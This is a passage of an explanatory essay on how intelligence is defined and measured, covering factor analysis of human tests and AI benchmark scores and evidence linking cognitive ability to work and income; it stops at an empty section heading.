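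Cassandra, the Trojan princess in Greek myth, foresaw the fall of Troy, but a curse ensured that nobody believed her, so her predictions didn't help her. She would be extremely intelligent if intelligence were only the ability to predict, but less so if it also included benefiting from predictions, even though the fault lay with her audience.

The second half of Chen's definition makes the claim "more intelligent agents benefit more from their predictions" partly true by definition, but whether better predictors benefit more is still an empirical question. It could also make intelligence depend on wealth. If two investors both foresee that a share will rise by 10%, the one with $1,000 can gain $100 and the one with $1 billion can gain $100 million. The definition separates thinking from wealth only if the ability to benefit means something other than the size of the gain.

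A purely epistemic definition, which counts only accurate beliefs, leaves out benefits. Suppose it rains on seven days out of ten. One forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain every day, while another gives 90% on the days when it rains and 10% on the others. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The first forecaster's average error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the second's is 0.1² = 0.01. We can tell that the second is much more accurate without knowing what either forecaster wants or gets.

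If intelligence is defined as having accurate beliefs, whether it helps achieve goals is a fully empirical question. A machine that only watched the world could be highly intelligent and achieve nothing. Accurate beliefs might even do harm, since a founder who knows that most new restaurants fail may never open the one that would have succeeded. But someone still has to decide which beliefs count. If beliefs about rain count for more than beliefs about the number of pebbles on a beach because rain matters to people's plans, the definition still depends partly on success.

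| Definition | True by definition | Observation that would refute the wider effect claim |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy: computational part of the ability to achieve goals | Improving that part helps if all else stays the same | Agents with better computation usually lose to richer or stronger ones |
| Yudkowsky: efficient optimization across domains | More intelligent agents achieve more with equal resources | Less efficient agents usually win by spending more |
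| Gignac and Szodorai: maximal capacity for novel goals | More intelligent agents can do better at new tasks that require thought | They do no better at familiar tasks with ordinary effort |
| Chen: predicting and benefiting from predictions | Greater intelligence includes benefiting more from predictions | Better predictors gain no more than worse ones |
| Epistemic: accurate beliefs | More intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs | Agents with more accurate beliefs achieve no more than others |

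### High scores and poor reasoning

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues in his 2009 book *What Intelligence Tests Miss* that broad definitions of intelligence conceal the finding that intelligence tests measure some mental abilities well but don't directly measure rationality. He defines rationality as having beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that serve one's goals. He coined "dysrationalia" for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence.

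If rationality is part of the meaning of "intelligent", a highly intelligent person who reasons badly is close to a contradiction. When someone who scored high on an intelligence test reasons badly, people will probably decide that he wasn't so intelligent after all, or that the test was faulty. If intelligence instead means the abilities the tests measure, they can ask how often high scorers reason badly, and about what.

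Stanovich and Richard West investigated this in studies published in 2008, using university students' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, as a measure of cognitive ability. In one problem, students read that a car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. Some read that it was a German car that American authorities might ban, and others that it was an American car that German authorities might ban. Nearly four in five wanted to ban the German car from American roads, but only about half thought Germany should ban the American one. Students with high SAT scores showed this bias as much as the others did.

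Stanovich and West also found correlations near zero for many other biases, including the tendency to keep spending on a failing project because of money already spent. Ability did help with some problems, such as judging the argument that roses must be living things because all living things need water and roses need water. The argument is invalid, since cars with radiators need water too and aren't alive. Many students accept it because the conclusion is true, and those with higher scores are more likely to notice the flaw.

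Stanovich's explanation resembles the distinction between maximal capacity and typical effort. On a test, people are told to think hard, and their score measures how well they do it. In ordinary life, they first have to notice that a question calls for hard thinking. The students in the car problem had no reason to suspect that the car's nationality was influencing them.

The gap between ability and rationality is smaller than these studies alone suggest. University students have a narrower range of SAT scores than the general population, which tends to lower correlations. In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a long test of rational thinking that covers many kinds of problem. Total scores on it correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability, which means the two measures share about half of their variation. People with higher cognitive ability are therefore usually more rational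 too, but many exceptions are possible.

These results count against a definition like Gloor's, which includes rationality in intelligence. That definition would make "more intelligent people are more rational" partly true by definition, although the correlations show that the relationship depends heavily on the kind of problem. The results are weaker evidence about success in life, since a student who judges German cars unfairly may still run an excellent business.

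### Whether thinking can be separated from tools and culture

All of these definitions assume that we can distinguish an agent's thinking from whatever else helps it, but this is difficult. For example, a medieval merchant who had learned to multiply with Arabic numerals could do his accounts faster than an equally gifted one who knew only Roman numerals. The Arabic numerals were in the first merchant's head, so they seem to be part of his thinking, but they were also a tool that other people had invented and taught him.

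Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, raise a related difficulty for computer scientist Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. They imagine a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or dress himself, or even obtain paper to write on. He adapts badly when resources are short, but he seems highly intelligent. Crosby and Shevlin call such a person a "Fragile Genius" and think most of us are like this. We would struggle to find food, build shelter or treat injuries without our culture and technology, which have let people develop skills that our neolithic ancestors could not have imagined, such as quantum mechanics.

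If the composer's talent exists only because of a musical tradition, and he can write symphonies only because other people feed him, there may be no separate part of his success that is due to thinking. This fits Vinding's view that cognition is one tool among many. McCarthy's "computational part" would then have no definite size.

Economists often deal with inputs that depend on one another. In the exchange that *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* continues, Hanson recommended a production function, a formula that gives a system's output on a particular task from its inputs and features. One can use it to ask how much the output changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

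Suppose that what people achieve is their skill multiplied by their resources. Nadia has a skill of 2 and resources of 3, so she achieves 6. The formula gives no reason to attribute a half, a third or any other share of the 6 to her skill. She would achieve nothing if she lacked either skill or resources, which suggests that all of the 6 is due to each.

Comparing Nadia with someone else doesn't help. Omar has a skill of 4 and resources of 5, so he achieves 20, which is 14 more than Nadia. If we first raise Nadia's skill to 4, she achieves 12, a gain of 6, and Omar's greater resources account for the other 8. If we first raise her resources to 5 instead, she goes from 6 to 10, and the extra skill then adds 10. So skill accounts for either 6 or 10 of the 14, depending on the order of the changes.

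Skill and resources interact completely in this example, but we can still measure what more skill would add for each person. One more unit of skill would raise Nadia's result from 6 to 9, a gain of 3, and Omar's from 20 to 25, a gain of 5. In general, the gain from a unit of skill equals the person's resources, so it is different for Nadia and Omar.

The separability objection defeats claims such as "intelligence accounts for 80% of human success", but not the claim that more cognitive ability would help a particular agent in a particular situation. Researchers can test the second claim by giving people with different cognitive test scores the same tools and the same task, or by running two AI models with the same software, budget and time limit.

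Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that measurements of this kind still require somebody to decide how to value the output, which is hard for products such as essays and designs. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, so counting copies doesn't help, and market prices only reflect how other people have valued things.

Another choice is whether to hold resources fixed, since people can use intelligence to acquire them. Suppose one more unit of skill would also earn Nadia one more unit of resources. She would then achieve 3 × 4 = 12, a gain of 6 rather than 3. The smaller figure suits an employer who will supply all her equipment. The larger one suits someone who wants to know how far she could get on her own. It depends on how easily she can turn skill into resources where she lives.

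## Intelligence as a name for abilities that rise together

McCarthy, Yudkowsky and others tried to specify exactly what intelligence includes. Scott Alexander, who, writing as Yvain, defended the word against XiXiDu, thinks the word can be informative without an exact definition. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he describes concepts as "bundles of useful correlations".

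Alexander uses strength as an example. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and many other contests. We don't need to list them all, because the same person will almost certainly win every one. If we compare Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, one might win at boxing and the other at lifting weights, so there may be no answer to which of them is stronger. The word is still useful for most other pairs. Similarly, Alexander takes "Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler" to mean that Einstein is better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and much else, although there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

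Alexander compares two correlations to show that mental abilities go together about as closely as physical ones. Verbal and math scores on the SAT correlate at 0.72, and people's left-hand and right-hand grip strengths correlate at 0.76. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that when we pick two test-takers at random, the one with the higher math score also has the higher verbal score about 76% of the time. For grip strength, the person with the stronger right hand also has the stronger left hand in about 77% of pairs.

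Alexander also explains what would prove him wrong. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped anyone win a fight, people could fairly abandon "strength" as a worthless concept. Likewise, "intelligence" would be worthless if skill at mathematics were unrelated to skill at reading, riddles or learning how machines work.

On this view, "intelligent people are good at most mental tasks" is still close to a tautology. The empirical claim is that someone who is good at some of these tasks will probably be good at the others. This is a version of statement (c), that success at one kind of task predicts success at different kinds. If we call a student intelligent after seeing only her mathematics, we are predicting that she will probably write good essays too, and we could be wrong. We need separate evidence to know whether test scores also predict success at work and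 in life.

In *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist* (2020), a post on his blog Economics from the Top Down, Blair Fix objects that any such measure depends on somebody's choice of tasks. Kasparov would look like an unmatched genius on a test of chess alone, and less exceptional with every other game added. Fix simulated people with unrelated skills at thousands of tasks and averaged each person's results. The more tasks he included, the more alike the averages became, because each person's strengths and weaknesses cancelled out.

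An average of many abilities distinguishes people well only if the abilities are correlated. Suppose people take 100 tests, and the standard deviation of scores on each, a measure of how widely they spread around the average, is 15 points. If the tests are unrelated, people's averages have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, so hardly anyone stands out. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the standard deviation of the averages is about 10.7 points.

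### Extracting a general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others that seemed unrelated. Psychologists have since found that, in many populations and sets of mental tests, every test correlates positively with every other. They call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman thought a single general ability, which he called *g*, produced the pattern.

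Suppose many people take four tests, with these invented correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

In Spearman's model, each score depends partly on *g* and partly on something specific to that test. The correlation between a test and *g* is the test's loading. If the tests have nothing in common except *g*, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. We can use this to work out the loadings from the table:

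(vocabulary loading)² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

The vocabulary test therefore has a loading of 0.9. Dividing its correlations with the other tests by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory.

We can now check whether one factor is enough. The loadings imply that arithmetic and memory should correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and puzzles and memory at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Both match the table. If arithmetic and memory had correlated at 0.7, we would have needed another factor to explain whatever else those two tests had in common.

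A test's squared loading is the share of its variation that *g* accounts for. The four squares are 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, so *g* accounts for about 58% of the variation on average. Many researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the total variation as possible. For the same table, the first component captures about 67%, which is higher because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

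*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that, for people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. It also cites research in which general factors from different sets of tests correlated above 0.95. This partly answers Fix, because swapping one set of mental tests for another needn't change who scores high. But mental tests mostly involve sitting at a desk, and a set that included music, sport and charm might give a different result.

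### A common cause or a summary

The calculation doesn't show why the scores rise together. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the regularity. Spearman believed in psychological *g* and thought of it as mental energy. Later psychologists suggested it was faster or more efficient processing in the brain.

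The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor could arise without a general ability. He supposed that each test draws on many small mental processes and that different tests share some of them. If two tests each use ten independent and equally important processes and share seven of them, their scores will correlate at 0.7, even though people don't differ in any general ability.

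In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, the mutualism model, in which abilities help one another grow. A child who reads well can learn more from a mathematics textbook, and practice at following a proof might help her follow an argument in prose. The model can produce a positive manifold even if the abilities would be unrelated without this help.

For a simplified example, suppose each of four children would reach a level of either 3 or 6 in reading and in mathematics if neither subject helped the other. With help, each ability grows to that level plus half of the child's final level in the other subject:

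| Child | Reading without help | Mathematics without help | Final reading | Final mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Chloe | 6 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Daniel | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Ben's final levels, for instance, are 8 in reading (3 plus half of 10) and 10 in mathematics (6 plus half of 8). If neither subject helped the other, the correlation between them would be zero, because a child who reached 6 in reading would be equally likely to reach 3 or 6 in mathematics. With that help, the final levels correlate at 0.8. Factor analysis of several abilities linked like this would produce a strong general factor, although no single capacity caused it.

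The two models can fit the same table of correlations but predict different effects from an intervention. Suppose a teacher raises Alice's unaided reading level from 3 to 6. Alice then matches Chloe, with 10 in reading and 8 in mathematics, so her mathematics has improved by 2 without any mathematics teaching. In Spearman's model, by contrast, reading lessons would improve her mathematics only if they raised *g*, not if they improved only the part specific to reading.

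Alexander's view doesn't depend on which model is right, because a group of correlated abilities can have many causes and still deserve a name. He gives several reasons why different kinds of strength go together, including age, health, hormones and a liking for exercise. His reasons for mental abilities include schooling, nutrition and exposure to lead. He thinks biology matters too, but cites a correlation of only about 0.2 between brain size and intelligence.

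### Predicting with a number that nobody can raise directly

Vinding accepts that a single measure of human intelligence can be meaningful, but compares it to a country's gross domestic product (GDP). In his response to the conversation about lions, he describes GDP as highly informative and predictive of a lot, yet dependent on countless things and leaving out a great deal. He thinks world GDP is a far better guide to how well a randomly chosen person can achieve a wide variety of goals than that person's IQ is.

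If we know a country's GDP per person, we can make a good guess about how many of its homes have refrigerators. But a government can't raise GDP directly. It has to build a power station, improve a port or train more engineers, and GDP rises because output rises. If statisticians start to count work they used to miss, measured GDP also rises, but no more homes have refrigerators. A summary can predict an outcome because it reflects many of the things that produce the outcome, and changing the summary without changing those things doesn't change the outcome.

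The psychologist Eric Turkheimer makes the same point in *Does IQ measure cognitive capacity?*, written for his project Genetics and Human Agency. He imagines an "HQ", or health quotient, that averages blood pressure, cholesterol, lung function and other measurements. HQ would probably predict medical bills and deaths, but people wouldn't search the brain for a health centre. A drug that lowered cholesterol would improve a patient's HQ without helping her lungs.

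Like Howe, Turkheimer distinguishes describing how well someone thinks from explaining it by an inner capacity. He admits that the explanation is sometimes plausible. For example, he takes a low IQ score in a person with a severe brain injury to reflect what the person can do as well as what they actually do. But he doubts that the positive manifold proves that IQ measures a capacity. The correlations fit either a general factor with some special abilities or a set of related abilities with no general factor, and upbringing could produce a general factor just as biology could.

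Heredity doesn't settle whether intelligence is a single thing either. Turkheimer reports that the IQs of children adopted at birth correlate at 0.3 with those of their biological parents, which suggests that genes matter. But he expects HQ to be heritable too, because blood pressure and cholesterol are, and HQ would still be an average of measurements rather than a single thing in the body.

Vinding also observes that nobody seems to fear that a country's GDP will explode once it reaches a certain level. This is a good reason not to assume that a general factor can improve itself, but it doesn't rule out feedback among the abilities the factor summarises. Rich countries, for example, can afford schools and machines that make them richer. Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it. Whoever opens it becomes stronger, although "strength" is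 only a bundle of correlations. He says the example shows that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

### Do the abilities of AI models rise together?

Researchers now run the same calculations on AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies the method to language models, describes the analogy with people as mathematical rather than cognitive. A general factor among models would mean that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, whether or not they think as people do.

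In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, in a sample of just 29 models. Ilić and Gignac then found one general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. *ADELE technical blog* cites these conflicting early results as a sign that researchers haven't yet met the conditions for discovering AI abilities this way, such as a wide enough range of tests.

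More recent analyses mostly find one large factor along with some smaller patterns. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that a single factor fits well, but that two benchmarks that include math correlate more than the factor predicts. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor across ten benchmarks, each with a loading above 0.76. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also found one dominant factor, but up to three components were larger than random data would produce.

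The largest of these samples is in Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis on 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.64. Scores on questions about penguins listed in a table correlated at 0.93 with scores on questions about coloured objects, but scores on judging whether sentences about sport are plausible correlated at only 0.11 with scores on working out who is lying in a chain of statements.

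Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a smaller general component. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks with software but weak at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model family.

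| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation that the factors explain |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

The percentages come from different methods and different samples, so they don't show that the general factor is stronger in one sample than in another. But all four analyses found that models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others.

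Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of "general capability", according to Epoch AI's documentation. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the calculation estimates models and benchmarks together. Models count as more capable if they score well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models score poorly on them. A simple formula of this kind is

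expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − d))),

where *c* is the model's capability and *d* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and one that is 2 units above it should score about 88%. As with chess ratings, we can compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided that other models link their results.

The index assumes that, if not for chance, benchmarks would rank models in roughly the same order. Its single number can't show that one model is better at programming and another at vision. Epoch AI supports the assumption with rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks order the models. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and only slightly lower, 0.68, for those in different categories. But Epoch AI also offers separate indices for mathematics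 and software engineering, which would be of little use if one number captured everything.

### Release dates, model size and training

Scores rise together partly because newer models are better at almost everything. A model from 2020 will probably do worse than one from 2025 at both programming and chemistry, even if the two skills are unrelated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that this inflates correlations between benchmarks that have few results spread over many years.

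Most of the general pattern remained after Krakauer corrected for release dates by calculating how much better or worse each model did than its date would suggest. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variation explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%.

Krakauer also compared models released close together. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among models from the next six months. He attributes the fall to developers specialising their models. The evidence for a fall is weak, because each period includes only seven models with all five scores. Some benchmarks were also getting too easy. When most models score close to full marks, the differences between them are partly noise, which lowers correlations even without specialisation.

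After subtracting the general component, Krakauer found mostly negative correlations between benchmarks, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that models improve at some abilities by getting worse at others. But subtraction tends to produce negative correlations by itself. If we subtract a student's average from each of her five marks, the remainders must add up to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. When five tests contribute equally and vary equally after the subtraction, the remainders correlate at −0.25 on average. Krakauer's average therefore isn't evidence of a trade-off. The individual correlations are more informative. School arithmetic still correlated positively with programming, and competition mathematics with advanced science, which suggests smaller groups of related abilities.

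Model size could also explain the general factor. Kearns corrected the scores on each task for a model's number of parameters, the values learned in training, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In the uncorrected scores, the dominant factor tracked model size, and Kearns concludes that it is best understood as a proxy for size rather than a general ability.

That conclusion is too strong. Size accounted for less than half (47%) of the variation in the dominant factor, and a correlation of 0.48 among tasks is still substantial. Kearns acknowledges that the analysis can't establish causes. If size does explain the factor, that would support Alexander's expectation that larger networks with more training data will do better at a wide range of mental tasks. Developers can't raise a general factor directly, just as governments can't raise GDP directly, but they can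 build a larger model. If this improves many abilities together, size is a common cause of them, even if it isn't a mental ability itself.

Training is harder to separate from ability. As Krakauer points out, language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers work to improve scores on well-known benchmarks. Identical training text can't explain a difference between two models, but more or better text may improve a model's results on many tests at once. The model may also have seen some of the test questions during training.

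Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated but improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on each one separately. Similarly, pupils at the best schools may be good at both swimming and French because they are taught both, but more swimming practice won't improve their French.

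In the deep world, a model that gets better at mathematics should also get better at a task its developers never considered. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for each improvement, although a company with enough money might still raise its scores on every benchmark. Epoch AI found that Anthropic had concentrated on programming and similar work, and that its Claude models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. It counts this pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world.

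### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that a single scale suits AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026), they call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". They expect AI systems to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people don't show, and to make surprising mistakes even in subjects where they excel.

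Their main reason is that AI has a different structure and history. Octopuses and humans are both animals that have to find food and move around, whereas AI systems didn't evolve under such pressures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate the result with image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it the wrong label. Later experiments showed that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, which counts against some critics' conclusion that the programs don't really understand anything. Humans also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, and these don't prove that we lack general intelligence.

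Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information. They argue that there is no correct way to weight different goals and environments, which is also a problem for Legg and Hutter's formula. They add that a single score loses more information when abilities are less correlated, and they think an IQ test is at best a sign of wider ability in one species. For example, skill at arithmetic is a fair guide to skill at reading among people, but a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone and can't read.

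Their claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly is doubtful for people, given the positive manifold, but more plausible for comparisons between species or between people and machines. Alexander partly agrees. He notes that birds can navigate by instinct without being clever in other ways, and he expects a large enough AI system to surpass people in many ways, though perhaps not all.

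The factor studies compare models only with one another, so they don't refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a mathematics test, and 10, 20 and 30 on a test of finding the way around a building. The models' scores on the two tests correlate perfectly. If an average person scores 40 in mathematics and 95 in the building, every model does better than the person at mathematics and worse at finding the way around. Someone told that the third model is more intelligent than the first can predict that it will score higher on both tests, but someone told only that it is more intelligent than a person can't predict how it compares with the person on either test.

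One way to find out how broadly the word "intelligence" is useful is to run a test that Epoch AI proposes. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure that models haven't seen its questions, and check whether scores on it correlate with general capability. They should compare models of similar size and age, because otherwise any correlation might only show that newer and larger models are better at everything. Strong correlations on many such benchmarks would support Alexander's use of the word for AI models. Correlations near zero would make it useless for comparing those models, just as "strength" would be useless for comparing people if their grip didn't predict how much they could lift.

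Training experiments would separate the deep world from the contingent one better than correlations would, since even a strong correlation could arise in the contingent world if a developer had trained its models separately for many unusual tasks. Researchers could take two copies of a model, give one extra training in mathematics, and test both on programming, vision and planning. If the extra training repeatedly improved these other abilities, that would favour the deep world or something like mutualism, whereas improvement only in mathematics would favour the contingent world.

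To decide whether AI is strange, we have to test people and models on the same unfamiliar tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would be wrong about a system if it beat most people on some of the tasks and this reliably predicted that it would beat them on the rest. They would be right if it kept beating people by a wide margin on some tasks and failing others that most people find easy. Someone still has to choose the tasks, and Epoch AI points out that we can't be sure which ones are unfamiliar to a model without knowing what it was trained on.

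## How much cognitive ability adds to success: evidence from people and AI systems

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the same is true of AI models, but a high score might still be useless outside a test. So if intelligence is defined narrowly as cognitive ability, the claim that it contributes to success could turn out to be false. Much of the evidence on this claim comes from employers, who test applicants and can later see how well the people they hired do the job.

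### Test scores and performance at work

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff. Handwriting analysis had almost no correlation with job performance (0.02), while general mental ability, roughly what different intelligence tests measure in common, had a correlation of 0.51. The 0.51 figure comes from an analysis for the US Department of Labor of over 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The correlation was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs, 0.40 for semi-skilled jobs and 0.23 for completely unskilled ones.

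If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants would be the better worker about 67% of the time. Schmidt and Hunter report that the standard deviation of output among workers is 19% of the average in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, 32% in skilled jobs and 48% in managerial and professional jobs. A skilled worker whose test score is one standard deviation above average should produce about 0.51 × 32%, or 16%, more than an average worker. The same calculation, using the correlations for their jobs, gives 28% for a manager and 4% for an unskilled worker. These figures are rough, because most of the studies used supervisors' ratings instead of measuring output.

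Researchers arrived at the correlation of 0.51 by correcting lower observed correlations for two problems. One is that supervisors' ratings are unreliable. The other is range restriction, which arises because researchers can measure the performance only of people who got the job. Height helps a great deal in basketball, for example, but it predicts little about which professionals score most, because few short people become professionals. If an employer hires the higher-scoring half of its applicants, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60% of that among all applicants. To compensate, researchers would raise the observed correlation by 67%.

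Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that researchers have applied large corrections for a narrowed range of test scores to many studies that didn't need them. Often the researchers tested current employees who had been hired another way, such as through an interview. Hiring by interview narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that people who interview well also score well on the test. The strongest correlation Sackett and colleagues found between cognitive ability and another selection method was about 0.5, and at that level the correction is usually less than 10%. They admit that they made the same mistake in their own research and taught it to their students.

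The revised estimate for cognitive ability is 0.31, and structured interviews replace it near the top of the ranking. Studies from this century suggest an even lower average correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after.

In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute the reasons for leaving studies of current employees uncorrected. Much depends on how employers choose, because an employer that combines an interview, school grades and a sample of work might narrow the range of ability much more than one that relies on an interview alone. Other critics object that the new estimates don't allow for the complexity of the jobs. The dispute is hard to settle because few of the original studies recorded the scores of applicants who weren't hired.

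With a correlation of 0.31, the higher scorer would be the better worker in 60% of pairs instead of 67%, and the skilled worker in the example would produce 10% more than average instead of 16%. But both estimates of the correlation are well above zero, so cognitive ability predicts success at work, and the dispute is about statement (e), that the effect is large.

### Education, occupation and income

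Tarmo Strenze's *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (2007) combined studies that tested people when they were young and followed them into adulthood. Intelligence correlated at 0.56 with their later education, 0.43 with occupational status and 0.20 with income. Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher test score went further in education about 69% of the time, had the higher-status job about 64% of the time and earned more about 56% of the time.

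The link is strongest for education, which consists largely of tasks like those in the tests. The low figure for income is harder to interpret because many capable people choose teaching or research over better-paid work, and people who never wanted a high salary haven't failed by earning a low one. Strenze also found that parents' social position and school grades predicted success about as well as intelligence did.

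Because the tests came first, the later success can't have caused the scores. But a third factor could have caused both. Wealthy parents can pay for good schools, which raise test scores, and can also introduce their children to employers. Comparing siblings removes some of this influence, though they can still differ in health and schooling.

Test scores can also lead to success even if the ability they measure doesn't contribute to it. If medical schools admitted applicants by height, tall people would earn more on average because more of them would be doctors, even though height doesn't help anyone diagnose an illness. Universities and employers that select people by test score may create a link between scores and success in the same way. This is less of a problem for the studies of job performance, which compare people who do the same work.

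The best evidence that cognitive ability causes success would come from changing people's ability and watching what happens to them. Researchers can't easily do this, but the introduction of iodised salt came close, because a lack of iodine before birth impairs brain development. An American salt producer began selling iodised salt nationwide in 1924. Achyuta Adhvaryu and colleagues, in *When It Rains It Pours* (2020), compared people born shortly before and after the change, in areas with more and less natural iodine. Those who had gained most from the new salt before birth later had higher incomes. This supports a causal effect, although iodine deficiency also harms health in other ways that could reduce earnings.

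### A plateau among top earners

Even if cognitive ability helps most people, it might stop helping above a certain level. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol appeared to find such a limit in *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (2023). They used records of about 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean for all the men. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in earnings.

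*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), by Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris, seems to contradict this. They analysed four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, and found no level of ability beyond which people's education, work, health or social life stopped improving, and no disadvantage to being more able. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line to the data explained on average only another 0.1% of the variation in outcomes.

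The two findings are compatible because Keuschnigg and his colleagues looked at how able people are at each level of income, whereas Brown and his colleagues looked at how successful people are at each level of ability. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are very able. Of these, 40% earn a high salary and another 4% make a fortune, compared with 10% and 1% of the other 800. Then 80 of the 160 high earners are very able, as are 8 of the 16 people with fortunes. Average ability is the same in both groups, so it has reached a plateau, but a very able person is still four times as likely as anyone else to make a fortune.

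The Swedish plateau could therefore occur even if extra ability stays useful. It shows that a very high income is poor evidence of exceptional ability, and that ability hardly explains which well-paid men earn the most. In the imaginary town too, among people who earn at least a high salary, the very able and the others are equally likely to make a fortune (one in eleven).

Brown and his colleagues' data are much better for testing a threshold at an IQ of 120, a common guess, than one at 145. On a bell curve, about 4,400 of their 48,558 people would have an IQ above 120, but only about 65 above 145. David Lubinski and his colleagues have studied the top of the range more directly by following people who did exceptionally well on tests as young adolescents. Differences in ability within this group still predicted who would earn higher degrees and patents.

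A commenter in the discussion of *The Futility of Intelligence* suspected that an IQ above about 135 for men, or 125 for women, tends to make people lonely and hard to work with, because so few others can follow their thinking. The commenter relied on a summary of a reanalysis of Terman's study of gifted children, which is weaker evidence than the four large studies. If the commenter were right, the harm would come from living among people who think less quickly, and wouldn't be a general effect of thinking well.

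### Marginal returns to intelligence

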